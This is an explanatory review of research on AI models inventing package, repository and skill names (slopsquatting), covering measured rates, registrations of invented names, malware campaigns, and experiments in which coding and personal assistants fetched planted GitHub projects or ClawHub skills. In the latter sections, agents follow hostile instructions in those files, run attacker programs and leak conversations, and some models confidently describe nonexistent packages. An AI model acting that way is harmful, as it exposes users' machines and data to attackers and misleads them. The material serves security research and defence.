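Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names. Churilov has withdrawn these numbers, but news articles still repeat them. Each model's rate fell by about a fifth in the new version, for reasons that apply to any count of invented names.

The largest correction concerned import names. The early versions treated every name in a Python import statement as a package name, so a correct line such as `import cv2` could count as an invented package. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this error accounted for 189 of the 296 references that Churilov removed.

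Another 51 of Haiku's references were to packages that existed when the model named them. The early versions missed these because they checked names against package lists from 2025, and the packages were newer. The new version compares each package's creation date with the time of the answer, so a name still counts as invented if somebody registered it after the model wrote it.

Another 44 references were not valid package names, for instance because they contained a space or a line break, so an attacker could not register them. The remaining 12 were spelling variants of real packages or names whose status Churilov could not determine.

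The published count of shared names also had an arithmetic error. It was 127, but the stored data gave 139. Of those 139 names, 26 appeared only in correct import statements and others belonged to existing packages, which left 104.

Churilov's correction table, which matches import names to packages, covers about 1,157 of them, so rarer mismatches still count as inventions. The study also misses some invented names because it reads only the first package in each `pip install` command and ignores other installation tools.

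An agent may try to install an import name after a "module not found" error, so whether to exclude import names from the count depends on the risk under study. Churilov's rule partly allows for this by keeping any name that appears at least once in an install command.

The counting method had an even larger effect in an earlier case. Spracklen and colleagues measured rates of 5.76% for GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4, and they report that another researcher's preliminary tests had found 24.2% and 22.2%.

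### Small models that run locally

Many developers run small open models on their own computers, and the improvement since 2024 is less visible in these models. Djire and colleagues tested eight of them, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, by asking for package recommendations for 4,000 tasks in four languages. They did not count built-in modules. Mistral 7B had the lowest reference rate of invented names, at 16.1%, and the smallest Qwen model had the highest, at 47.9%.

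Within each family, the larger model invented package names at a lower rate than the smaller one. The difference was 18 to 20 percentage points for DeepSeek, Google's Gemma and Qwen. Most models had their highest rates in Rust or Ruby, and the smallest Qwen model invented 63.1% of its Rust packages. Most earlier work had covered only Python and JavaScript, but *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) covers Rust.

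Raj and Sahu (2026, *Names Can Hurt*) tested local models with 300 prompts they wrote themselves. About 140 were ordinary programming tasks, 55 involved obscure libraries, and 105 were meant to provoke an invented name. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered first, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B took over when the smaller model kept failing. A detector flagged 179 of the 823 package names it examined (21.7%).

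That number happens to equal the rate for open models in the 2024 study, but it measures something else. Only half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, so the share of invented names is about 11%. The other half were real packages that the detector flagged as suspicious, for example because they listed no maintainers. Raj and Sahu did not examine each of these packages, and some may be legitimate niche projects. Their sample also overrepresents failures, because they ran the larger model only on prompts that the smaller one had failed on.

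Results by type of prompt are a better guide to everyday use than a single average, which mostly reflects how many hard prompts the researchers included. On data engineering tasks, the smaller model always produced an answer without flagged names within two attempts. On the prompts most likely to provoke invented names, it failed 73% of the time.

In Raj and Sahu's work, the measured failure rate also depended on how they extracted package names from the answers. Their first program mistook words such as "and" and "github" in ordinary sentences for package names, and it counted 79% of the prompts as failures. Reading only the code lowered the rate to 57%, and adding a table that matched 24 import names to their packages lowered it to 30%. The three tests used overlapping but not identical prompts, so these differences are approximate.

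### When the request contains the invented name

A model can also pass on an invented name from the user's request. The user may have read the name somewhere, or another model may have suggested it. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for mathematically impossible algorithms, and others for packages or features that did not exist. A language model judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels in 130 of 138 test cases.

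Models with up to 7 billion parameters accepted 84% of impossible tasks, while models with at least 80 billion accepted 32%. The gap was smaller for tasks involving nonexistent packages and features, where the rate was 88% for the smaller models and only fell to 61% for the larger ones. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepted all 22 requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package. Dasu and colleagues conclude that larger models learn more about what is impossible, but not about what is missing from a registry.

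Even MiniMax-M3, which had the best overall result, described one nonexistent package as a Microsoft product, supplied an install command and documented its options. Across all models, two thirds of the failures came with no warning.

Models caught misspelled names 86% of the time but accepted correctly spelled fictional names 94% of the time. The agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested showed the same weakness for plausible names. Djire and colleagues saw a similar effect in small models, whose rates rose by up to 45 percentage points when prompts contained made-up package names.

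These figures are not comparable with Churilov's, because Dasu and colleagues measured how often a model accepts a false name, while Churilov measured how often a model invents one unprompted.

### Newer models and agents with tools

The models behind all these rates worked from memory and, unlike a coding agent, could not search a registry or run an install command and read the error. An agent might correct an invented name, but only if nobody has registered it. Churilov's rates therefore describe what a model is likely to suggest, which may differ from what an agent installs.

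For models released since summer 2026, the closest evidence concerns version numbers. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks, three times each, to two agents that could use tools. One was Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, and the other was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash running in OpenCode. The researchers recorded whether each agent chose the latest version of the package it needed, but did not report how often the agents invented package names.

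Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that counted, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. The results depended heavily on whether the agent looked up the version. In Python and npm projects, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest version, and none of their choices were outdated. GitHub's reusable build actions have no such command. Both agents wrote those versions from memory, and the versions were outdated in all 30 runs.

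Agents did not always use the right tool when they had it. Before writing the configuration of a Java project, Opus looked up versions in the main Java registry in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14 of 30. In one run, DeepSeek saw the latest version and still chose an older one "for predictability". In another, it doubted a genuine new release because the version number "doesn't sound real".

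Some outdated choices were deliberate, because the newest release would not work with the rest of the project. The study also provides little evidence about invented names, because Sharma and colleagues built every task around one of the ten most downloaded packages in its ecosystem. Models have seen those names many times and are least likely to get them wrong.

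## What has been registered under invented package names

An invented package name does no harm until somebody registers it. Confirming a slopsquatting attack requires evidence that a model produced the name before anyone had registered it, that an attacker registered it for that reason and published harmful code under it, and that somebody installed the package because a model suggested it. Each of the best-documented cases up to December 2026 lacks part of this evidence.

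### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

Security researcher Bar Lanyado described the attack in 2023, nearly two years before anyone called it slopsquatting. In a follow-up at Lasso Security, Lanyado asked four models how to carry out a wide range of programming tasks. The models repeatedly recommended a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist on PyPI. Hugging Face offers a command-line program of that name, but it comes as an optional part of another package, `huggingface_hub`.

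In December 2023 Lanyado published an empty package under the missing name, `huggingface-cli`. Security scanners download new packages automatically, so Lanyado also published an empty package with a meaningless name to see how many downloads came from scanners. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024) reports that `huggingface-cli` received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. By February 2024, the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included Lanyado's package, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). Lanyado searched GitHub and found several large companies that used or recommended the package.

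The experiment showed that an outsider can register a name that models recommend and that many machines will then fetch the package, but it is less informative about why they fetched it. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says it is unclear whether generated code caused them. A developer who had seen the command `huggingface-cli` in a tutorial could have guessed the package name without a model. Anyone who followed Alibaba's instructions would also have added to the total. Download counts also don't measure the number of people, since an automated build can fetch the same package many times a day.

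ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* describes Lanyado's harmless package. No attacker took part, despite the headline.

### A name that spread through copied skills

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, was looking for documentation with commands to run npm packages that nobody had published. One such package, `react-codeshift`, appeared in more than 200 GitHub repositories in December 2025 and in 237 by the time he registered the name on 14 January 2026.

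In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026), Eriksen traced all of them to a single change to one repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 agent skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions for the agent to run `npx react-codeshift`, followed by file paths that resembled those of the real tools. The npx command, which comes with npm, fetches and runs a package in one step.

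Other people then copied the skills, though none of the repositories was a major project. About 100 repositories were forks, which are copies of a whole project under another account, and kept the skill file in the same place. One user copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories. Others moved it to different folders, translated it into Japanese or replaced npx with the equivalent command from another package manager. The name therefore spread mostly through copying, and less through models inventing it again, and it could reach an agent running on any model.

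Eriksen's package was empty, and its download count showed whether anyone was still trying to run it. By Eriksen's account, an unused package usually gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and services that copy the registry, and none afterwards. `react-codeshift` got about 74 on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen took these later downloads as proof that agents were carrying out the instructions in the skills.

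That reading is reasonable because the name appeared in files written for agents. But it is based on 12 downloads, and the count doesn't show whether an agent ran the command or a person pasted it. npx asks for permission before installing a package that isn't already on the machine, so an agent or a person probably agreed each time.

Registering the name neutralised all 237 copies without anyone having to correct the files, because the command now fetches an empty placeholder. The protection lasts as long as Eriksen keeps control of the package.

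### Twenty-five registrations in six months

Lanyado and Eriksen each picked a name they already knew to be in circulation. Churilov's study is broader because it follows all 2,282 names that the five models invented, and because some of those names became public by accident.

On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket a list of the names that all five models had invented. The next day, Churilov mistakenly put the list in the study's public code repository, and it remained available there or in an open archive until 7 November. Earlier versions of the paper had also printed 13 of the names. Churilov used the mistake as a natural experiment, reasoning that if publication helps attackers, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

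The published group contained the 104 names that all five models had invented, and the main comparison group contained 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the models had invented. Churilov set the plan before checking the registries and compared only names of similar length and frequency, which left 87 published and 101 unpublished names. By 7 November, people had registered none of the 87 and two of the 101. Across the whole set, they had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each.

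Publication had no detectable effect, but the study could only have detected a large one. In the main comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower among published names to one 2.5 points higher. Churilov calculates that, with groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. A rise from 1% to 3% would have meant two or three registrations among the 87 names instead of about one, which could easily happen by chance.

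The list may also have reached few people. The archive recorded 20 downloads, and one stranger's copy of the repository still contains the names. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody advertised such a list to criminals. Attackers may not need a list, because they can query the models themselves.

Churilov classified the 25 registered packages mainly from the registries' own records:

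| What somebody published under the invented name | Packages |
|---|---|
| Package with files that Churilov did not inspect | 22 |
| Empty package that its publisher describes as a name reservation | 1 |
| Package with no code, under a name printed in an earlier version of the paper | 1 |
| Malware, which npm later replaced with a placeholder | 1 |

Of the 25, 22 were on PyPI and 3 on npm. Churilov does not infer motives from the registrations, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. Ordinary developers may also have chosen some of them, because a plausible name that a model invents can also occur to a person starting a new project. The study has no comparison group of plausible names that models do not invent, so it cannot show whether 1% is higher than the normal rate.

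Schipper looked up four package names that a paper from August 2026 had given as examples of what models invent, and all four existed on PyPI. One of them, `tabula`, is more than a decade old, much older than the models, so its author cannot have been trying to exploit them.

### Names that had already carried malware

The one registration that carried malware is the strongest evidence in Churilov's study that invented names can become dangerous. The models produced the name in April 2026, when no such package existed. Somebody later published a package under that name, and OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, now lists it as malicious. Churilov does not report whether anyone installed the package or whether the attacker knew that models had produced the name.

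The models also suggested at least 23 names, separate from the 25 registrations, that malware had used before the study began. Thirteen were npm names that npm had already taken over with placeholders, and ten belonged to malicious packages that are no longer on PyPI.

The models may have learned these names from pages about the packages, so the attackers did not necessarily choose them because models wrote them. Churilov still considers such names natural targets because the models keep suggesting them after the malware is gone. This is less of a concern for the 13 npm names, because npm's placeholders prevent outsiders from registering them.

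### From registrations to risk

It is tempting to combine Churilov's two main figures. Suppose that 4% of the package references a model writes are inventions, and that somebody registers 1% of invented names within six months:

0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

By this calculation, four in every 10,000 references would point to an invented name that someone has since registered. This figure is not an estimate of the risk of attack.

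The 4% is a share of references, while the 1% is a share of distinct names, and models write some names far more often than others. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names appear an average of 26 times each, and the others 1.7 times. Registering one shared name therefore exposes about as many references as registering 15 others.

Most of the registered packages are also not known to be hostile. Counting only the one with a malware record, the share of names falls from 1% to 0.04%, and the product falls to about 0.002%, or two references in 100,000. The 22 packages that Churilov did not inspect could raise that figure.

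A reference to an invented package name does not always lead to an installation, because the agent may look up the package first, the user may refuse the command, or nobody may run the code.

The calculation also leaves out 161 names that Churilov excluded because somebody had registered the packages before the models were tested. Most of these packages may be legitimate, but an attacker's package would be left out of the 4% in the same way. For example, a model that recommends `huggingface-cli` today is naming a package that exists, because Lanyado registered it.

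### Malicious packages and doubtful motives

In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads and called the campaign PhantomRaven. Each package contained only a harmless script, but npm fetched a second package from the publisher's own server during installation. The second package collected email addresses and details of the machine and its build systems. Koi Security said the publisher had chosen names that AI assistants invent, such as `unused-imports` in place of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`.

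The report does not show a model producing any of these names. People shorten long names too, and Neupane and colleagues had already catalogued attacks that drop a prefix. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more packages from the same publisher. They also describe the campaign as slopsquatting, but suggest that one group of names relied on developers leaving out the owner's prefix, and other names imitated a company's private packages.

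In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Aikido's Durnas acknowledges that nobody can prove what the attackers intended, though the names fit the pattern. In early February 2026, `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week. Durnas says these may come from AI recommendations, old documentation or other packages that depend on it.

On 11 March 2026, a day after publishing their report, Misal and Raj added that the PhantomRaven packages were allegedly the work of a known security researcher. They still considered the packages malware because the code collected far more data than a researcher would need, nothing identified the packages as research, and the publisher had used more than 50 throwaway accounts. Six days later, they added that the publisher had contacted them, denied any malicious intent, and said the data was meant to prove to companies that their build systems were vulnerable, and possibly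 to support bug bounty claims. Misal and Raj softened their wording and noted that no passwords or keys appeared to have left the victims' machines, whereas Koi Security had described credential theft.

Bug bounty researchers publish some of the packages recorded as malicious, which complicates any count of attacks. In the notes to a podcast episode, OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, attributed 25% to 41% of the malicious packages entering OSV between October 2024 and January 2025 to these researchers. The same episode presents an npm package with 168,000 downloads as an example of an attacker exploiting an invented name. The download total can't confirm this, because it doesn't show where the name came from or why people installed the package.

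A wave of npm packages in August 2026 was clearly malicious, but its connection to AI was unclear. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that the packages installed software for stealing data and controlling the victim's computer. They needed no install script because the instructions told developers to load the library, which started the infection, so the new default in npm 12 would not prevent it. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846 packages and found that the malware tried to disable security monitoring on Windows.

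Despite its headline, OpenSourceMalware says only that the names appear to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype found that many of them combine a few recurring terms with other words. An attacker who produces hundreds of names this way could accidentally register one that models invent. The malware under an invented name in Churilov's study could have got there by a similar accident.

The account that comes closest to a complete attack is a second-hand anecdote in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026). According to Churchill, a coding agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. The model had invented the name, and an attacker had already registered it and filled the package with malicious code. The engineer checked the package by hand, as Softjourn requires for any package an AI recommends, and found a repository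 that was a few days old, with almost no downloads. The engineer did not install the package. Those signs alone do not establish that the package was malicious, because an honest new project would look much the same.

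## Invented repository and skill names

Pip can find a package on PyPI by name alone. Users often give only the everyday name of a repository or skill, so the agent has to supply the exact identifier. On GitHub, that identifier includes the owner's account, and on ClawHub it is separate from the title that people read. If the agent gets the identifier wrong, the user can receive the wrong resource even though the request contained no mistake.

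### Wrong owners for recent projects

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026) measured how often models name the wrong owner on GitHub. The researchers chose ten projects from 2025 that GitHub listed as trending, and five from 2013 to 2018 that are among the best known on the site. They gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic only the name of each project and asked for the command to copy it, repeating the request 100 times per model for each project. The models had no search tool and answered from memory.

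The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of queries about the recent projects and 0.9% of queries about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the correct owner in 100 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 did best but was still wrong 72.3% of the time, while both Gemini 2.5 models were always wrong. Press accounts such as SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* give 85% as the highest rate. That number comes from the paper's abstract but does not match its detailed results.

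A wrong owner name helps an attacker only if the attacker can control that account. In 27% of the queries about recent projects (1,602 of 6,000), the model named an owner that did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered the account and created the project under it. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects. Most of the other wrong answers named an account that somebody else already held, so an outsider couldn't register it. The user may still receive unrelated code if the account's holder has a project with the same name. Some answers contained only a placeholder such as "username", which does not lead to a project.

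Models often gave the same address repeatedly. In 26 of the 60 pairings, one address made up more than half of the answers, and in 12 it made up at least 90%. These counts include the few pairings in which the repeated address was correct. One model, however, produced 91 different addresses for a single project. Different models gave the same address less often. Of 1,616 distinct addresses, 18 were both free to register and named by at least two models.

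### New projects and obscure projects

The researchers attribute the gap between old and recent projects to training data. A model can recall a project's owner only if the project's address appeared in its training text, which is impossible for projects that started after the model's training cutoff (the date when that text ends). As evidence, they note that every recent project a model got right was older than that model's cutoff. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 always named the correct owner for two projects from January and February 2025.

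The experiment cannot separate age from fame, though. Each of the five old projects had at least 184,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while the recent ones had between 8,000 and 51,000. The researchers did not test any old projects that had attracted little attention, and these might do as badly as new ones. If only age matters, each new generation of models will learn last year's projects and fail on this year's, but if fame also matters, many older projects will stay at risk. Churilov's results for packages suggest that fame does matter, because models from 2025 and 2026 still invented more names for topics that had become popular in 2023.

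A project that has just become popular is vulnerable to name confusion because many people ask agents for it before its address has appeared often enough in training data for models to reproduce it.

### How applications change the error rate

A coding assistant can search the web before it copies anything, instead of relying on its model's memory. In Cursor's command-line agent, the share of wrong addresses for recent projects ranged from 0% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly because some models searched and others did not.

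Google's Gemini CLI searched in only about 15% of runs. In 500 runs on the ten recent projects, it produced the correct address in 10.6%, an existing but wrong repository or owner in 20.8%, and an address under an unregistered owner in 26.0%. In the remaining 42.6% it gave no usable address, which leaves an attacker nothing to register.

The wording of the request also changed the results. The researchers tried nine phrasings with three models in Cursor's command-line agent, and every category of phrasing led at least one model to a wrong address more than half the time. A newer version of the application helped only with some phrasings. In January 2026, the agent running Gemini 3 Flash named the wrong owner of one project in 65% to 75% of runs. The April version cut this to 5.6% for a direct request, but the rate was 90% for a request phrased differently.

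### Planted copies on GitHub

A wrong address causes harm only if the agent fetches what the attacker has put there and then acts on it. The researchers tested both steps with another trending project, for which most of the models they had queried gave the same wrong address. No one had registered the owner's name in that address, so they registered it and put a copy of the project there. They then asked six coding assistants for the project by its everyday name.

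The tests covered two harmful outcomes. In one, the assistant ran a program supplied by the attacker. In the other, it used its own tools to harm the user, for example by sending the conversation to an outside server.

| Assistant and model | Harmful outcome | Fetched the planted copy (of 20 trials) | Fetched it and acted on it (of 20 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ran the program | 7 | 5 (25%) |
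| Cursor, GPT-5.2 Codex | Misused its tools | 7 | 4 (20%) |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Ran the program | 17 | 6 (30%) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Ran the program | 10 | 4 (20%) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Misused its tools | 10 | 7 (35%) |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Ran the program | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Ran the program | 7 | 7 (35%) |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Ran the program | 11 | 9 (45%) |

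The overall rates of 20% to 65% combine two stages, fetching the planted copy and acting on it, and the tools differed at each. Copilot Chat fetched the copy in only 7 trials but acted on it every time. Cursor's command-line agent fetched it in 17 trials and acted on it in 6.

The assistants also differed in how many user requests the attack needed. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the README as soon as they had copied the project, so one request was enough. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat usually needed a second, ordinary question, such as how to run the project. The researchers report that no coding assistant refused because of the files' contents, even when the instructions were crude and openly addressed to AI agents.

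Twenty trials per row are too few to rank the assistants. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%, and 13 in 20 with a rate from about 41% to 85%. All the trials also used one project, for which the researchers already knew that models tended to give the same wrong address, so the typical project may be safer. The application versions date from early 2026, and such results can go out of date within months, as Cursor's agent changed between January and April.

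The test also did not involve GitHub's scans for malicious content. According to the researchers' ethics statement, the copy they published was harmless, and they added the hostile instructions only to the files on their own test machine.

### Install requests on ClawHub

Several skills on ClawHub can share a title, but each has a unique identifier in lower-case letters and hyphens. When a user asks for a skill by title, the agent application either converts the title directly into an identifier or searches ClawHub and installs the top result. A user who copies a title exactly from ClawHub can still receive the wrong skill, because the title and the identifier may have little in common.

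In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, the researchers asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by title, ten times each. Of the 140 requests, 127 led to an identifier that belonged to no existing skill, and the other 13 led to the right skill. For 12 of the 14 skills, at least nine of the ten requests led to such an identifier.

The researchers picked these skills to match two weaknesses they had already noticed. Seven had titles from which the assistant was likely to drop a word, and the other seven had titles that differed markedly from their identifiers. The 91% failure rate therefore applies to skills with such names. The experiment does not show how many of the more than 56,000 skills then on ClawHub have the same problem.

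Popularity did not protect skills as it seems to protect old GitHub projects. The researchers asked for ClawHub's second most downloaded skill 40 times, using four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The assistant chose the same unregistered identifier 38 times and a different existing skill the other two times.

Part of the cause seems to be the installation instructions that ClawHub supplies for agents, which the application adds to the prompt with every install request. The researchers suspect that the wording of these instructions leads models to treat part of a skill's name as filler. When they asked six models for the install command without the instructions, none shortened the name this way, although some invented other install commands.

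Language was another obstacle. Three of the 14 skills had Chinese documentation, and all 30 requests for them went wrong. Even a ClawHub search for each skill's English title did not list the genuine skill among the first ten results.

The same errors appeared in ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two related applications that can install skills from ClawHub. Across three skills and three applications, 85 of 90 requests led to an unregistered identifier.

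### From a wrong skill to a harmful one

For personal assistants, the combined rate for the two stages ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the application, the model and the harmful outcome. It was higher than for coding assistants, partly because nearly every request for the chosen skill went to the planted identifier. An agent is also supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so the second stage is easier for the attacker.

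The researchers measured the two stages separately and multiplied the results. Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, for example, fetched the planted skill in 8 of 10 trials. This copy was harmless. The researchers then installed a hostile version themselves on their own machine, and it worked in 10 of 10 runs, for a combined rate of 80%. As with the coding assistants, the test did not include the marketplace's own scans, and it used a single skill.

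Once the hostile skill was in place, every combination of application and model leaked the conversation in all ten runs. The attacker also gained control of the command line in every run with the Claude models, but in only 4 of 10 runs with GPT-5.4 Codex in OpenClaw. That was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused to continue.

The harm can come well after installation. The hostile skill took effect when the user later asked the assistant to use it, and by then the user might have forgotten how it got there.

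### Asking an agent to recommend a skill

In these experiments, the user already knew which skill they wanted. Many people instead describe a task and ask the agent what to install, which gives the model more room to invent a name. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Skills That Don't Exist* with 15,000 prompts, of which 5,000 were real questions from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. The other 10,000 came from the descriptions of the most popular skills on SkillsMP, a catalogue of skills from public GitHub repositories.

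Yuan and colleagues ran the prompts through 12 configurations, four of them standalone models and eight of them agents. Every configuration except Claude Opus 4.7 had a web search tool, and the prompts told those systems to search before recommending anything. Claude Opus 4.7's training data ran to January 2026, a month after Anthropic published the Agent Skills standard. They counted a skill name as invented only if it appeared in none of the registries and catalogues they checked and in no skill file on GitHub.

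| System | Distinct names recommended | Of these, invented | Invented share | Prompts with no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,602 | 363 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no search | 2,051 | 753 | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,039 | 2,982 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5,771 | 2,965 | 51.4% | 46.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini | 1,231 | 287 | 23.3% | 92.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini | 4,677 | 1,193 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
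| OpenCode, Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 4,389 | 1,208 | 27.5% | 69.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3,770 | 1,100 | 29.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 234 | 81 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.5 9B | 4,551 | 1,719 | 37.8% | 80.0% |
| OpenCode, Granite 3.3 8B | 4,874 | 2,693 | 55.3% | 69.0% |
| OpenCode, Ministral-3 8B | 4,830 | 2,994 | 62.0% | 81.8% |

Every system invented names, and the averages for models (36.0%) and agents (36.9%) were almost the same. Web search did not solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues explain that many invented names describe a common task or borrow the name of a well-known program. A search for such a name finds plenty of relevant pages even if no skill of that name exists.

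Training on newer data did not solve the problem either, although the test was weak. Claude Opus 4.7 may have learned what skills are, but its training data covered only the first weeks of a catalogue that now lists more than 1.7 million skills.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference and mostly replaced one plausible wrong name with another. Larger models sometimes did better. In a test on 4,000 of the prompts, the share of invented names fell from 51% for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 to 30% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

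### What the percentages count

These percentages count each distinct name once, however often the system recommended it, so they do not measure the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose an agent recommends one real skill 90 times and ten invented skills once each. Ten of its eleven names, or 91%, are invented, but only 10% of its recommendations are. The study's prevalence figures do not show how much the two rates differ in practice.

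Yuan and colleagues compare their range of 6.5% to 62.0% with the 5.2% and 21.7% that Spracklen and colleagues found for packages, and conclude that the problem is worse for skills. The comparison does not establish this, because the package rates count every reference.

The published rates also count some text fragments, such as web addresses, that cannot be skill names and that the study's own definition excludes. Without them, the rate for Ministral-3 8B rises from 62.0% to 70.1%, while the rate for GPT-5.4-mini stays at 6.5%.

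The average invented share also varied by type of prompt, from 29.4% on prompts built from real skills to 43.1% on forum questions. The forum questions are closer to what people ask, but many had no matching skill, so the only correct answer was to recommend nothing. The researchers had also found these questions by searching for phrases such as "best plugin", and then instructed the systems to answer with skill names. An answer that named a popular code editor therefore counted as an invented skill, even though the editor exists and might have been useful. In an ordinary conversation, the agent could have recommended the editor as a program.

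This difficulty does not affect the 29.4% figure, because a correct skill existed for every prompt. But a model can also name a real skill that is unrelated to the user's request. In a smaller test with 2,000 prompts, four open models working without extra help named the correct skill for 1.7% to 20.7% of the prompts that had one.

All eight agents recommended nothing for more than half of the prompts. Claude Code recommended a skill for about one prompt in eleven and produced 81 invented names, while the same model without the agent application produced 2,982. The invented share was 34.6% for Claude Code and 49.4% for the model alone, but a user would notice a larger difference than the one between these percentages because Claude Code recommended skills so rarely. Recommending nothing was often the right response, because the prompts told the systems to leave the answer empty if they were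 unsure.

The study's total of 5,669 distinct invented names is inconsistent with the counts in its table. Yuan and colleagues report that 410 of these names came from more than one system and the rest from a single system each. Even if all 12 systems had produced each of the 410, the table's counts for each system could add up to at most 10,179, but they add up to 18,338. Either the total leaves out many of the names in the table, or one set of counts is wrong. The figures for how many names the systems share depend on this total, but the finding that every system invents names does not.

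### Whether invented skill names come back

To measure how often invented names recur, Yuan and colleagues ran 500 of the prompts ten times each on seven systems. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, it gave its most common invention for that prompt in 7.8 of 10 runs on average, and in 53% of cases it gave the same one every time. For open models, the average was only 1.5 to 2.0 runs. Sonnet's inventions would therefore be much easier for an outsider to predict, although some open models invented names more often in the main experiment.

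Of the invented skill names, 410 (7.2%) came from several systems, and these made up 15.3% of the recommendations of invented skills. Churilov found a stronger concentration for packages, where under 5% of the invented names made up 42% of the references.

Yuan and colleagues also calculate that 25 names would cover 63% of Claude Sonnet's invented recommendations in the repetition test, and that 500 names would cover 57% across all seven systems. These numbers probably overstate what an attacker could achieve, because they come from asking the same 500 questions ten times. Real users ask different questions, many of which would produce names outside the sample.

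Of the 5,669 invented names, 851 (15.0%) match a package on PyPI or npm, perhaps because the models reused the names of familiar software. Most of the others are not misspellings. More than half (56.1%) differ from the closest real skill by at least six characters, compared with 48.6% for the invented Python packages that Spracklen and colleagues collected. The comparison covered only 22,805 real skills, so some names may be closer to a skill it left out.

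To test whether an invented name could lead to an installation, Yuan and colleagues published a harmless skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code kept inventing. In an isolated environment, they gave Claude Code the prompt that had produced the name, and it recommended the skill again. When they told it to install the skill, it searched GitHub, found their repository and installed the skill from there. This single demonstration does not show how many users would tell the agent to install the skill, or whether the agent would pick the attacker's copy if several repositories used the name.

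### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Criminals were publishing harmful skills before either study appeared. In early February 2026, Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that most of them had professional-looking documentation that told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and the number of malicious ones had risen to 824.

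By these figures, about 12% of skills were malicious at first and about 8% later. Unit 42 cites a higher early estimate from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks. The two companies examined different sets of skills.

Only a small part of the campaign relied on name confusion. Koi counts 29 skills, about 8% of the 341, that imitated the name of ClawHub's command-line tool. Its published list contains 28 of them. Of those, 22 are the tool's name followed by random characters, which nobody would type by accident. A user or an agent could plausibly have reached the other six by mistake.

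The other names mostly advertised something attractive, such as a wallet tracker, a video downloader or a bot for betting on predictions. About 160 mentioned a known company or service, such as YouTube or Google Workspace. Neupane and colleagues would probably put some of these in their "familiar term" category. But an honest skill that summarises YouTube videos would also mention YouTube in its name, so the name alone does not show that the publisher was posing as the company.

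Koi does not link any of the 341 names to a name that a model invented. People or agents could have found these skills by searching for a task, so even an agent that always supplied the exact identifier would have been at risk.

ClawHub has since added automated scanning. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that public marketplaces are still full of fake skills and that the security company's own malicious test skills passed the scanners of ClawHub and other services. It does not count how many of the fakes imitate a real skill's name.

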